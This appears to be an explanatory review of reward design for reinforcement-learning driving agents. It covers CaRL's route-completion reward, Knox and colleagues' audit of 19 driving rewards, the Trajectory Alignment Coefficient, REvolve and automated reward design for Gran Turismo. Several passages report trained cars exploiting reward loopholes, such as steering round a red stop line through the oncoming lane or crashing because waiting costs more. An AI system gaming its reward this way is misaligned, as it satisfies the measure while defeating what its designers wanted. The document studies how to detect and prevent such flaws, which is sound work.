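A parked car is easy to detect from its driving score, but the slowing at green lights showed up only in pictures of individual drives with the speed printed on them. CARLA counts infractions for driving too slowly, but Roach's count of 7.12, in the benchmark's units, was lower than the 7.67 of a rule-based planner with a much higher driving score. A better check would compare speeds on the approach to green lights with speeds on similar stretches of road without lights.

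### Paying for progress along the route

The replacement reward is

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T,$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step. Each factor $p_{i,t}$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the payment for a lesser fault. Driving in an oncoming lane cuts it to zero, for example, and a predicted collision within the next second halves it. Six serious faults end the drive, among them collisions, running a red light and standing still for 90 seconds. The terminal penalty $T$ is 1 for a collision or a red light and 0 for everything else. The main cost of a crash is the rest of the route, for which the car can no longer earn anything.

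This changes which actions are rewarded early in training. A car that stands still gets no points. On a one-kilometre training route, a car gets one point for every ten metres, so one that drives properly for 50 metres and then hits something gets 5 − 1 = 4. Even a car that soon crashes therefore scores more than one that never sets off, and it scores higher still if it drives a little further before the crash.

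Jaeger and colleagues give three principles for designing a reward. The total reward should be finite, so that a car can't collect it indefinitely at a traffic light. The designer should specify what the car has to do but not how, which rules out targets from a hand-written planner. The policy that maximises the reward should also maximise the measure used to evaluate the car, in this case the driving score.

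The published reward follows the second principle only loosely, because it includes some advice about how to drive. It also gives cars less reward for driving away from the centre of a lane. Without that penalty, the cars ignored lane markings and drove in an unnatural-looking way.

Waiting can still be worthwhile when the total reward is finite. Uncomfortable driving or a predicted collision reduces the reward for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds. Without discounting, the car would maximise its total reward by stopping until the reduction expired and then collecting the full reward for the rest of the route. A discount factor of 0.99 happens to remove this incentive, because a delay of 500 steps shrinks all later rewards to less than 1% of their value.

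With the new reward, Jaeger and colleagues could train on 300 million steps with mini-batches of 16,384, which took a week on one machine with eight GPUs. The driving score averaged 64 over three runs, compared with 31 for a similar set-up trained on ten million steps. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner, scored 73, but the benchmark gave it the type and settings of each staged hazard, which no ordinary perception system could supply. The trained car was faster than the planner, averaging 16.4 km/h to 12.5, but it completed only 82% of its routes, often because it missed motorway exits.

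These results support the claim that training with the simple reward can make use of much more data, but they are weaker evidence that it is better at a fixed amount of data. When each reward was used with the mini-batch size that suited it better, the simple reward's score was 38 ± 3, against 34 ± 7 for the other, a small difference for five runs each. Roach's score of 22 in the final comparison came from its original settings and ten million steps, so the 42-point gap between it and the final car reflects much more than the difference in reward.

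*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, a separate evaluation from 2025, reports that the finished car received driving scores of 42.8 and 74.4 on two CARLA benchmarks, so its performance varies considerably with the test. The evaluation did not test the mini-batch result.

### Where adding up rewards worked

Jaeger and colleagues found the same problem with a reward that adds up separate terms. The nuPlan simulator replays short scenes from recorded traffic, and its score adds up progress, distance from danger, speed-limit compliance and comfort. When they trained a car on a reward with the same additive form, its score in reactive traffic rose from 90.6 to 93.1, though they also doubled the training data. In preliminary experiments in the CARLA simulator, however, this type of reward made driving worse, because a parked car gets full marks for comfort, speed-limit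 compliance and distance from danger.

They attribute the difference to how the drives begin. A nuPlan car starts at the speed of the recorded human driver, so the policy experiences driving from the outset. If the car stops, replayed traffic may run into it. Both factors make it hard for the policy to settle into staying parked. An additive reward can therefore work well when training starts in the right states, which is consistent with the theory of stalls.

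The researchers designed their simple reward to avoid misspecification, but they had to fix it in nuPlan too. Scenes there last a fixed 15 seconds, and once a car had finished its route, it could earn no more reward by avoiding a crash. The cars drove aggressively for short-term progress until the researchers added a bonus for every step survived.

Many designers still build the reward as a sum of terms and adjust it to discourage standing still. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) uses a long weighted sum in CARLA, with an extra term for low speed, and ends a drive when the car stays slow for too long. These additions may keep the car from staying parked, but the designer still has to choose the weights.

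### A better benchmark score is not a human judgement

The third design principle ties the reward to CARLA's driving score, which ignores comfort. The reward includes comfort limits, but Jaeger and colleagues set them wide because they had no human reference values for CARLA's vehicle physics. A car can brake at up to 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity, without a comfort penalty. In nuPlan, where the limits come from human drives, the figure is about 4 m/s². They acknowledge that the resulting driving might be uncomfortable in a real car. They did not ask people to judge it, so the rise from 2 to 38 is evidence about the stall but provides little evidence about the remaining preference gap.

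*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap between making progress and driving comfortably can be. It trained cars with PPO on a reward that covers only reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. On a standard nuPlan test, these cars made progress in 99% of scenes, as often as a rule-based planner, but scored 39 out of 100 for comfort, compared with the planner's 95. The reward in *CaRL* covers more, and its car scored about 89 for comfort on the same test.

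Cars trained with a richer reward drove somewhat more like people. On a realism scale where recorded human driving scores 0.80, the simple reward scored 0.64 and the richer one between 0.65 and 0.68, depending on the driving style. The cars with the richer reward also trained on varying weights, so the extra terms may not account for all of the improvement. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that simple lane-following with a collision check nearly solves the nuPlan test. Their rule-based example beat the *CaRL* car on that test, so a high nuPlan score is weak evidence that a car can negotiate with other drivers.

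### Cars that train against copies of themselves

Distelzweig and colleagues used *self-play*, in which the same policy controls many cars at once and so learns to deal with copies of itself. The best-known driving example is Gigaflow, a 2025 system that covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. It handles conflicting reward terms by giving each car random weights for them and telling the policy what those weights are, so one network learns many driving styles. After training, engineers still have to choose weights for the finished car that match what people want.

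Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with much smaller networks on a map of Tartu in Estonia. On one set of CARLA routes, their two policies had driving scores of about 30, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Their reward function gives a small bonus for every step at 2.5 m/s or more, but the cars got stuck in 17% of the test scenarios. Sometimes a car pulled out to pass another, met an oncoming vehicle, and neither gave way. At other times a car stopped in the middle of a tight turn that it had room to complete. The researchers suspect that the training map had no such turns. If so, the car stopped because the road was unfamiliar, which need not involve a stall or a faulty reward.

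They also found a clear loophole at traffic lights. Their reward penalises a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line spans only the lane entering the junction, so some cars steered round it through the oncoming lane. They attributed about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they watched to this behaviour. Most of the others happened because CARLA, unlike the reward, also penalises a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. The benchmark counts both as the same infraction, so the researchers needed the recordings to tell a fault in the reward from a difference between its rules and CARLA's.

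To test whether the policy used stop lines, researchers staged 63 encounters between two cars, then reran them with the lines hidden from the policy. The car that gave way changed in only one encounter, so they found no evidence that the policy used the lines. The reward had no term for stop lines. An engineer could apply the same test to the green-light problem by hiding the light from a finished policy and seeing whether the car still slows down.

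More self-play does not necessarily fix these faults. Distelzweig and colleagues trained for 100 billion steps, and the cars with the simple reward had almost no at-fault collisions when they drove among copies of themselves. Among cars controlled by a standard rule-based traffic model, their collision rate was about ten times higher and did not fall steadily with training. The gap was even larger for cars trained with the richer reward. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage for self-play over training a single car with the same PPO objective.

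Some researchers use human driving to guide training instead. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained to maximise reward may behave unpredictably around people, and adds a reward for resembling a model of human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that, with 100 training maps, 30 minutes of demonstrations cut the at-fault collision rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, while three hours cut it only to 21.8%. Training on 1,000 maps without demonstrations lowered the rate to 5.8%, so in this experiment a greater variety of roads reduced collisions more than human demonstrations did.

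## Nineteen published driving studies checked for reward flaws

Researchers noticed the slowing at green lights only after they had trained a car and studied pictures of its drives. Engineers can also examine a reward function on paper, before any car has learned from it. Knox and colleagues did this for 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, in an audit released as a preprint in 2021 and published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. The 19 include every such publication they had found at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue when they began, plus some from respected driving venues. They picked ten of the 19 arbitrarily and tried to reconstruct each reward function in full, mostly by writing to the researchers involved.

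They developed eight "sanity checks", which amount to these questions:

1. Does the reward include hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that the hints leave the best policy unchanged?
2. Does a drive that people agree is worse get the higher return?
3. Does the reward accept more crashes than people would?
4. Does a trained policy do something unwanted that raises its return?
5. Does the reward leave out an outcome that people care about?
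6. Does it count one outcome twice, for example through a collision penalty and a charge for repairs?
7. Did the designers tune the reward by trial and error until the car behaved?
8. Does the publication leave out part of the problem, such as the discount factor or the conditions that end a drive?

In the preprint, a "yes" to any of the first four questions reveals a fault, and a "yes" to any of the rest is a warning. In the journal version, Knox and colleagues also count the fifth as a fault. They judge that all ten reward functions leave out at least one outcome that matters in driving, though they call this judgement highly subjective. Most of the functions include time, collisions and progress in some form.

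### Hints about how to drive

Thirteen of the 19 publications used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. Their reward functions favoured keeping to the lane centre, overtaking, steering straight or staying away from other vehicles. These behaviours are usually desirable, but Knox and colleagues point out that it is easy to think of situations where they aren't. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

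Fuel use belongs in the reward because people want to save fuel. A fuel penalty does discourage accelerating, even out of the path of a lorry, but with the right weights, using a little fuel to gain a lot of safety raises the total reward, as people would want. Nobody wants a centred car for its own sake, so a policy that gives up something else to stay centred makes the drive worse.

One team noticed that its simulated racing cars did not take the best line through bends, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track. Of the eight closely studied publications that used reward shaping, none separated the shaping terms from the true reward, and only three reported returns.

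Reward terms added as hints can also stall learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that combining a lane-centring reward with safety rewards may trap the policy in a local optimum where the car follows slow traffic indefinitely.

### Shaping that keeps the best policy

There is a way to add hints without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that says roughly how promising it is. The shaping reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

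$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a drive of $T$ steps, these rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero wherever a drive can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That depends on where the car started and not on how it drove. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, and their order stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

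Suppose a car gets a point for each metre it moves closer to the office and loses nothing for moving away. It could earn points on every lap by circling a roundabout. With a reward based on a distance potential, the car loses those points as it moves away again. With discounting, the gains and losses may not balance exactly on each lap, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but the discounted total of these points is the same for every policy, so the car gains nothing by circling.

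*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that the potential must be zero in every state that ends a drive, including a crash. If the potential is the number of metres covered, a car that drives 500 metres gains 500 points (ignoring discounting) and loses them all if it crashes. With an ordinary reward for progress, the car would keep them. Arriving also cancels the shaping points, so the true reward has to include something for reaching the destination.

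The guarantee of potential-based shaping covers which policy is best, but not whether training finds it. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), learning speed can vary with the choice of potential. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox adds that people often overlook the method's assumptions, including the use of a table of states instead of a neural network. None of the eight closely studied publications with reward shaping used the potential-based method or discussed any other guarantee.

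### A crash halfway or a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared two imaginary drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. They presume that everyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, because a collision appears impossible in the tenth study's task. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return.

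The table gives the undiscounted returns from their appendix. The scales differ, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town, learner that first imitates people | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town, learner that directs a motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Town, reward based on a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
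| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Crowded junction or bend | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Junction with hidden traffic | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

(For the crowded junction, the preprint prints a crash return of −516. Its reward formula gives about −2,342, which also fits the preprint's later result for that study.)

In the first row, the car earns a point per metre, loses 0.00002 points for crashing and loses 2 for leaving its lane. Bigger penalties don't necessarily help. In the second row, the car loses 1,100 points for a crash and a second in the oncoming lane, but at 60 km/h it earns 36 points per metre and recovers the loss in 31 metres. The calculation assumes a one-kilometre route, but any route longer than about 60 metres would give the same ranking.

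Discounting would not fix these seven reward functions, because it shrinks a penalty at the end of the drive more than the reward for earlier progress. Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to the racing game. Without that game, six of the remaining eight reward functions fail.

A car trained with a reward function that fails the check may still avoid crashing. All seven functions give the highest return for arriving, so a policy that can arrive reliably will do so. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that a car learned to drive safely even with a collision penalty of zero, as long as it earned no further reward after a collision. The researchers credit their shaping reward, which guided the car to anticipate and avoid risks. The flaw matters when safe arrival is unlikely, as in thick fog. People would leave the car parked, but these reward functions favour setting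 off.

Something similar can happen mid-drive. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car that is stuck behind an obstacle and drives into it because the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for a collision. Under the roundabout reward, the car loses one point for each second it waits and 10 points for a collision, plus one more if it leaves its lane. A collision also ends the drive, so a car that would otherwise stay stuck until time ran out would score higher by crashing if more than eleven seconds remained.

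### How many kilometres per crash

The reward functions for the crowded and hidden junctions rank the parked car above the crash. That still leaves open how many crashes they would accept in exchange for successful trips. Knox and colleagues compare the parked car with a gamble in which the car arrives with probability $p$ and crashes halfway otherwise. The two have equal value when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}},$$

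which gives the *indifference point*

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{crash}}}.$$

A policy that arrives more often than this scores better than a parked car. At the indifference point there are $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for each crash, and the crashed trip itself covers half the route. For a route of length $L$, the distance per crash is therefore

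$$D = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right)L.$$

If a 10 km trip earns 100 points, 50 of them for the first half, and a crash deducts 100 points, a drive that crashes halfway ends with −50. A parked car earns 0. Then $p = 50/150 = 1/3$, or one successful trip for every two crashes, and $D$ is 10 km. Under this reward, a car that crashes every 10 km scores the same on average as a parked car.

With a penalty $C$ above 50, the formula for this trip simplifies to $D = C/10$. The penalty has to equal the points the car earns over the distance people want between crashes. If the car earns 10 points per kilometre and people want a million kilometres between crashes, the penalty has to be 10 million.

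The published rewards fell far short of this. The hidden-junction reward allows a crash every 0.11 km, and the crowded-junction reward one every 1.02 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions allows crashes about 2,000 times as often as that. Their estimate therefore works out at roughly 2,000 km per crash. To match that, the 10 km trip above would need a penalty of 20,000.

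The comparison is rough because the human figures count collisions reported to the police, while a simulator can count every scrape. The two junction tasks also cover only 20 and 40 metres of difficult road, whereas the human figures cover all kinds of driving. These differences could explain part of the gap, but probably not a factor of 2,000.

Designers could choose the penalty less arbitrarily by expressing everything in money. Knox and colleagues suggest this and cite the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, $11.6 million in 2020. If the 10 km trip were worth $20, a death would cancel out the value of 580,000 trips, a penalty of 58 million points on the scale above. Most crashes kill nobody, so the penalty for an average crash would be far smaller, though still far larger than most of those in the audit.

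### A penalty large enough to stop the car

One objection to a large collision penalty is that it teaches the car not to move. With a penalty of 10 million, driving scores better than parking only once a policy can go a million kilometres between crashes, which no policy can do early in training. *DriveMind* offers some support for this objection. It reports that cars trained on an earlier reward function, whose heaviest term was the collision penalty, drove comfortably but often too cautiously.

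Jaeger and colleagues' route-completion reward gives 49 points to a car that crashes halfway and 0 to a parked car, so it fails the crash-against-parked check. But that same difference in points is why the reward got their cars moving early in training.

Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can keep the large penalty and help the learner in other ways, such as starting from a policy that already drives well enough. They also criticise the case for small penalties, because whether a given penalty discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on how well the car currently drives. A penalty mild enough to keep a beginner driving is too mild to deter a good driver from crashing, yet the true reward is supposed to define the task and should not change with the learner.

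They propose setting the true penalty at the level people want, starting training with a much smaller one, and raising it as the car improves. In the 10 km example, driving scores better than parking as long as the penalty is below 10 times the current number of kilometres per crash. That limit is 500 for a car that crashes every 50 km and 50,000 for one that crashes every 5,000 km. Once the penalty reaches its true value, the shaping is over and the best policy is the one people specified. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes PIES, a general method based on the same principle, which reduces the shaping rewards during training until they no longer affect which policy is best.

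Knox and colleagues did not test their proposal on a car, and they list a demonstration as future work. The last stages look difficult because, at a million kilometres per crash, even Gigaflow's 1.6 billion simulated kilometres would contain only about 1,600 crashes to learn from, each with an enormous penalty. Software can also undo the penalty without anyone noticing. Knox warns in his slides about *clipping*, which cuts rewards off at a fixed limit. If the limits are −1 and 1, a penalty of a million is reduced to −1, the same size as a reward of 1 for arriving.

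### Correcting a bad drive as little as possible

The loophole check needs a trained policy. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a drive in which the car does something undesirable, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and calculating the return of each version. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the fault. This resembles the comparison with a human driver, but the two drives differ in only one respect, so the result points to a particular behaviour. Someone has to work out what the rest of the traffic would have done in the changed version.

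They found no blatant loopholes in the 19 publications, and suspect that designers had already noticed the worst ones and adjusted the reward. Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, are unusually open about such adjustments. They needed a competent car on a simulated four-lane highway so that they could train other cars to make it crash. With a reward for any forward speed, the car learned to avoid collisions but was too timid. With a large reward for high speed, it only accelerated and soon crashed. After they lowered that reward, the car learned to change lanes to survive longer, but it kept switching between two or three empty lanes. Finally, they added a reward for staying in the rightmost lane and tuned it until the car drove reasonably.

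The published reward gives 0.5 per step for accelerating or holding top speed, 0.3 per step for being in the right lane and −1 for a collision. Without the lane reward, a car at top speed earns 0.5 per step whether it weaves or drives straight. The preference check catches this tie because it requires the better drive to score strictly higher, whereas a search only for bad drives with a higher return would miss it.

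The lane reward breaks the tie by specifying which lane to use, which is a hint about how to drive. It doesn't fix the collision penalty, because two steps at top speed still cancel out a crash. Under this reward, crashing halfway through a long drive would also earn a higher return than not setting off.

### Tuning until the car behaves

All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards wrote a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it and changed the terms or weights until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues object that this fits the definition of the task to one learning algorithm and one length of training. The same reward may then work badly with a different algorithm or after longer training, and comparisons between algorithms will favour the one used for tuning.

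Tuning the reward also mixes up the two causes of bad driving. If a car stays parked because learning has stalled, reducing the collision penalty may get it moving, but the low penalty then stays in the reward as if it expressed what people want. Knox and colleagues think that low penalties and shaping partly served to make learning easier in the studies they examined. They accept trial and error when it is used to tune a separate shaping reward, or when watching the car teaches the designer something new about what people want.

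In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that experts fitted rewards too closely to the conditions of the test. Knox's slides report that 92% of 24 experienced practitioners had used trial and error for their latest reward, and that in the study itself, 68% of participants overfitted the rewards they wrote for a simulated creature that needs food and water. One participant abandoned a reward that scored about 138,000 with one algorithm and chose another that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

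Most of the experts (83%) ranked situations by how desirable they were and gave the better ones more reward, without working out what the rewards would add up to. The driving rewards in the audit have the same weakness. A collision penalty of 10 looks much larger than a speed reward of 1 per step, but after eleven steps the car has earned more than the penalty would take away. The experts' task involved a creature in a small grid world, so the percentages may not apply to professionals who design driving rewards.

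### Later rewards

Reviews published since the audit find many of the same practices. Abouelazm and colleagues report that most of the reward functions they reviewed simply add their terms together, which gives safety no priority over progress, and that nine publications leave out comfort. Their review is only partly independent, since it includes at least five of the ten studies that Knox and colleagues examined closely. Delavari and colleagues, who reviewed work in CARLA up to 2025, list rewards for heading and smooth steering, and a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a car would also receive while parked. The 2025 survey of motion planning concludes that shaping still works in practice and that designers should examine its side effects carefully.

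None of this shows how many recent rewards would rank crashing above staying parked, but individual cases are easy to find. In the self-play work by Sisask and colleagues, each waypoint adds 0.25 to the reward and the penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is at most 2, so a car that passes more than eight waypoints before crashing scores higher than one that stays put. They vary the penalty to fill the roads with different kinds of driver. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for each collision, and lets cars carry on afterwards. A car that collides once and then reaches its goal ends with 0.25, more than it would get for not moving.

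Such sums take minutes, but the other checks take longer. Abouelazm and colleagues found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, and they consider the loophole check impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving. They suggest starting with software that automatically generates critical traffic situations. The check that compares crashing with staying parked covers only one pair of drives, and nearly everyone agrees on how to rank them, so a reward can pass it and still rank most ordinary drives differently from people.

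## Reward functions scored against human rankings of drives

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extended the comparison of a crash with a parked car to many pairs of drives and summarised the result as one number, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. An engineer can calculate it from the reward function, some recorded drives and a person's comparisons of those drives, without first writing down a true reward or training a policy on the reward function.

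### Counting agreements

The person looks at pairs of drives and says which drive in each pair is better, or that they are equally good. The reward function ranks the same pairs by return, using the learner's discount factor. The engineer then counts four numbers:

- $P$, the pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way
- $Q$, the pairs that they rank in opposite ways
- $X_0$, the pairs that only the reward ties
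- $Y_0$, the pairs that only the person ties

The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

It runs from −1, where the reward reverses every judgement, to 1, where it matches them all. Suppose a person ranks ten pairs without any ties. The reward agrees on 7, disagrees on 2 and gives both drives the same return in the last one. Then

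$$\sigma = \frac{7 - 2}{\sqrt{(7+2+1)(7+2+0)}} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{90}} \approx 0.53.$$

If there are no ties, a coefficient of 0.5 means that the reward orders three out of four pairs the same way the person does.

People can also rank gambles. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe trip earns 10, a parked car earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that arrives safely nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above the parked car. Most people would rank it below. The four options make six pairs, and the reward orders five of them as people do, for a coefficient of about 0.67. The coefficient gives the one dangerous error no more weight than a mix-up between two pleasant drives, so an engineer should also look at which pairs the reward got wrong.

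Adding potential-based shaping to the reward does not change the coefficient as long as both drives in each pair start from the same state. If they start from different states, such as a parking bay and a motorway, the shaping could reverse their ranking.

### Does the number help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, using Booth and colleagues' grid world, in which a creature needs food and water. Participants saw twelve recorded runs, ranked from best to worst, and chose between two ready-made reward functions at a time. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also had the coefficient, and 95% when a plot of the two rankings was added. They also rated the work as less demanding with these aids.

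This test favoured the coefficient. The "domain expert" ranking came from the task's own score, the number of steps the creature spent without hunger, and the researchers used the same score to decide which reward was better. Also, in eleven of the twelve pairs of rewards, the coefficient only had to separate a partly working reward from a useless one. One reward produced creatures that avoided hunger for an average of 30 to 52 steps out of 200, and the other fewer than two.

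*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. Another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights from scratch for Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. This time a person, one of the researchers, had compared 148 pairs of video clips. All participants saw the returns their weights gave to a sample of the clips, and six also saw the coefficient. Rewards from those six led to landings on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, against 20% for the other five.

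The difference was statistically significant, but it rests on very few people. Without the coefficient, four of the five rewards produced no landings on the pad, and the fifth produced landings almost every time. Here are all eleven rewards, ordered by coefficient:

| Coefficient | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|
| 0.81 | 99% |
| 0.76 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 60% |
| 0.73 | 17% |
| 0.68 | 0% |
| 0.64 | 99% |
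| 0.62 | 100% |
| 0.61 | 0% |
| 0.42 | 0% |
| 0.41 | 0% |
| 0.24 | 0% |

All the reward functions with a coefficient below 0.5 failed, so a low coefficient seems to be a useful warning. A coefficient between 0.6 and 0.75 is of little use for predicting how the trained spacecraft will behave.

The reward with a coefficient of 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. Its 17% has two plausible explanations. The spacecraft may have landed safely too rarely to learn how, which would be a stall. Or it may have learned to land wherever was easiest, because the reward didn't depend on where it landed, which would be misspecification. To find out, one could compare the trained policy's average return with that of a policy that reliably lands on the pad.

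### Training a reward to agree

Participants in the Lunar Lander study changed their weights more than 40 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues tried to automate the work. The coefficient itself is awkward to optimise. A small change in a weight usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the slope is zero. They replaced it with a smooth version, *Soft-TAC*:

$$\tilde\sigma = E\big[\,y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))\big)\big],$$

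where $y$ is 1 if the person prefers the first drive and −1 if they prefer the second. The function $\tanh$ rises smoothly from −1 to 1. When $\alpha$ is very large, each pair contributes almost exactly 1 or −1, and the average approaches the original coefficient.

The usual way to learn a reward from comparisons is to minimise *cross-entropy*, a loss that keeps growing as the reward becomes more confidently wrong about a pair. One mislabelled pair can then strongly counteract many correct ones. With Soft-TAC, a pair has almost no effect on training once the reward is confidently wrong about it, because $\tanh$ is nearly flat at both ends. This helps when the person made a mistake, but if the reward is badly wrong about the only three pairs that involve a cyclist, training may ignore those too.

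On Lunar Lander, agents trained on rewards learned with Soft-TAC landed on the pad in 70% of attempts, against 50% for cross-entropy, a difference that could easily be chance. The game's default reward achieved 100%. Results were clearer in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. From 1,429 pairs of drives, labelled automatically by lap time, Soft-TAC learned a weight of 7.0 for progress along the track, while cross-entropy learned 0.5. Best laps averaged 271 seconds for cars trained on the Soft-TAC reward and 278 seconds for those trained on the cross-entropy reward.

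Experts also ranked races from aggressive to timid, which gave 118 pairs. The reward Soft-TAC learned from a preference for timid driving gave nothing for overtaking and penalised collisions about five times as heavily as the default reward. Cars trained on it had fewer collisions than cars trained on the default reward and finished further back. Rankings of recorded drives can therefore be used to train a driving style, at least when designers have already supplied the right reward terms and only two weights are left to learn.

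Muslimani and colleagues prove that, if the labels are error-free and at least one available reward agrees with every ranked pair, the rewards that maximise Soft-TAC in the limit of very large $\alpha$ are exactly those that agree with every pair. Their experiments used $\alpha = 1$. Many different rewards can agree with every pair, and the rankings provide no basis for choosing among them.

### REvolve: breeding reward functions

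Adjusting weights can't add a term that the designer forgot. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) had a language model, GPT-4, write the entire reward function. Their system, *REvolve*, gives GPT-4 a description of the driving task and a list of the variables the simulator provides. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python, and each is used to train a policy in the AirSim driving simulator. People then watch pairs of 30-to-40-second clips, choose the better driving and tick boxes for what they liked or disliked.

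The system converts these choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, where beating a strong opponent raises a score more than beating a weak one. Reward functions whose cars score well become parents of the next generation. Half the time, on average, GPT-4 uses the comments to change one component of a single parent. Otherwise it combines the best components of two parents. This continues for seven generations.

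An earlier system, Eureka, also wrote several rewards at a time, but it kept and revised only the best one. Hazra and colleagues argue that the search for a reward can then settle too early on a local optimum, a design that small revisions don't improve. Suppose one reward produces smooth driving that is too slow, and another produces quick driving with jerky steering. If people slightly prefer the second, Eureka discards the first, including its smoothness term. REvolve can keep both and combine them later. It also divides its rewards into 13 groups that evolve mostly separately, so that one successful design doesn't take over all of them.

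A new set of judges compared the best policy from each method. To make the comparison fair, Hazra and colleagues had given Eureka the same kind of human feedback as REvolve. A human driver scored 1586, REvolve 1575, Eureka 1499 and a reward written by experts 1397. On the usual Elo scale, judges would choose REvolve's driving over Eureka's about 61% of the time and over the expert reward's about 74% of the time. A version of REvolve that replaced the human feedback with a hand-written score reached 1529, also ahead of Eureka. Keeping a population of reward functions may have mattered at least as much as using human feedback. However, each method had only two runs, because one generation took 50 hours on 16 GPUs.

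The near-tie with the human driver is limited evidence, because the judges saw only short clips from the environment in which the rewards had evolved. Hazra and colleagues also trained new policies with the winning reward in heavier traffic, where the human driver completed all 1,000 steps of each drive. The REvolve car lasted 135 steps on average, the Eureka car 99 and the expert-reward car 71. The researchers suspect that the policy's vision network sometimes missed oncoming cars, which a better reward wouldn't fix. Their hand-written score barely reflected the difference between the REvolve car, which got 0.68, and the human, who got 0.75.

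REvolve scores a reward function by the driving it produces after a fixed amount of training. A reward that makes the learner stall gets a low rating and is probably eliminated, which is useful to anyone who just wants a car that drives well. But a reward can also be eliminated because this particular learner failed to optimise it, even if the policy that maximises it is what people wanted. Knox and colleagues made the same objection to designers who tune a reward until the car drives as intended.

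### Gran Turismo: ranking rewards before training

Training a policy for every candidate is expensive, and the coefficient offers a cheap way to discard some candidates first. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, built this into a system that works from a written instruction. They asked for a car that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". One round goes like this:

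1. A language model, GPT-4o, writes ten reward functions.
2. The system calculates a version of the coefficient for each reward from the comparisons collected so far, and keeps the best five.
3. Each of the five rewards trains a policy.
4. A vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, compares every pair of the five policies from video and driving data.
5. A person comments on the winner, and the comments go into the request for the next ten rewards.

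After four rounds, the researchers used the last winning reward to train a new policy for longer. They repeated the process ten times and compared the results with GT Sophy, a racing policy that beats top human players. Experts had refined GT Sophy's reward over a long period. All ten resulting policies stayed within limits on collisions and time off the track, which the researchers had set from GT Sophy's record. Three of the ten also had a better average finishing position than GT Sophy.

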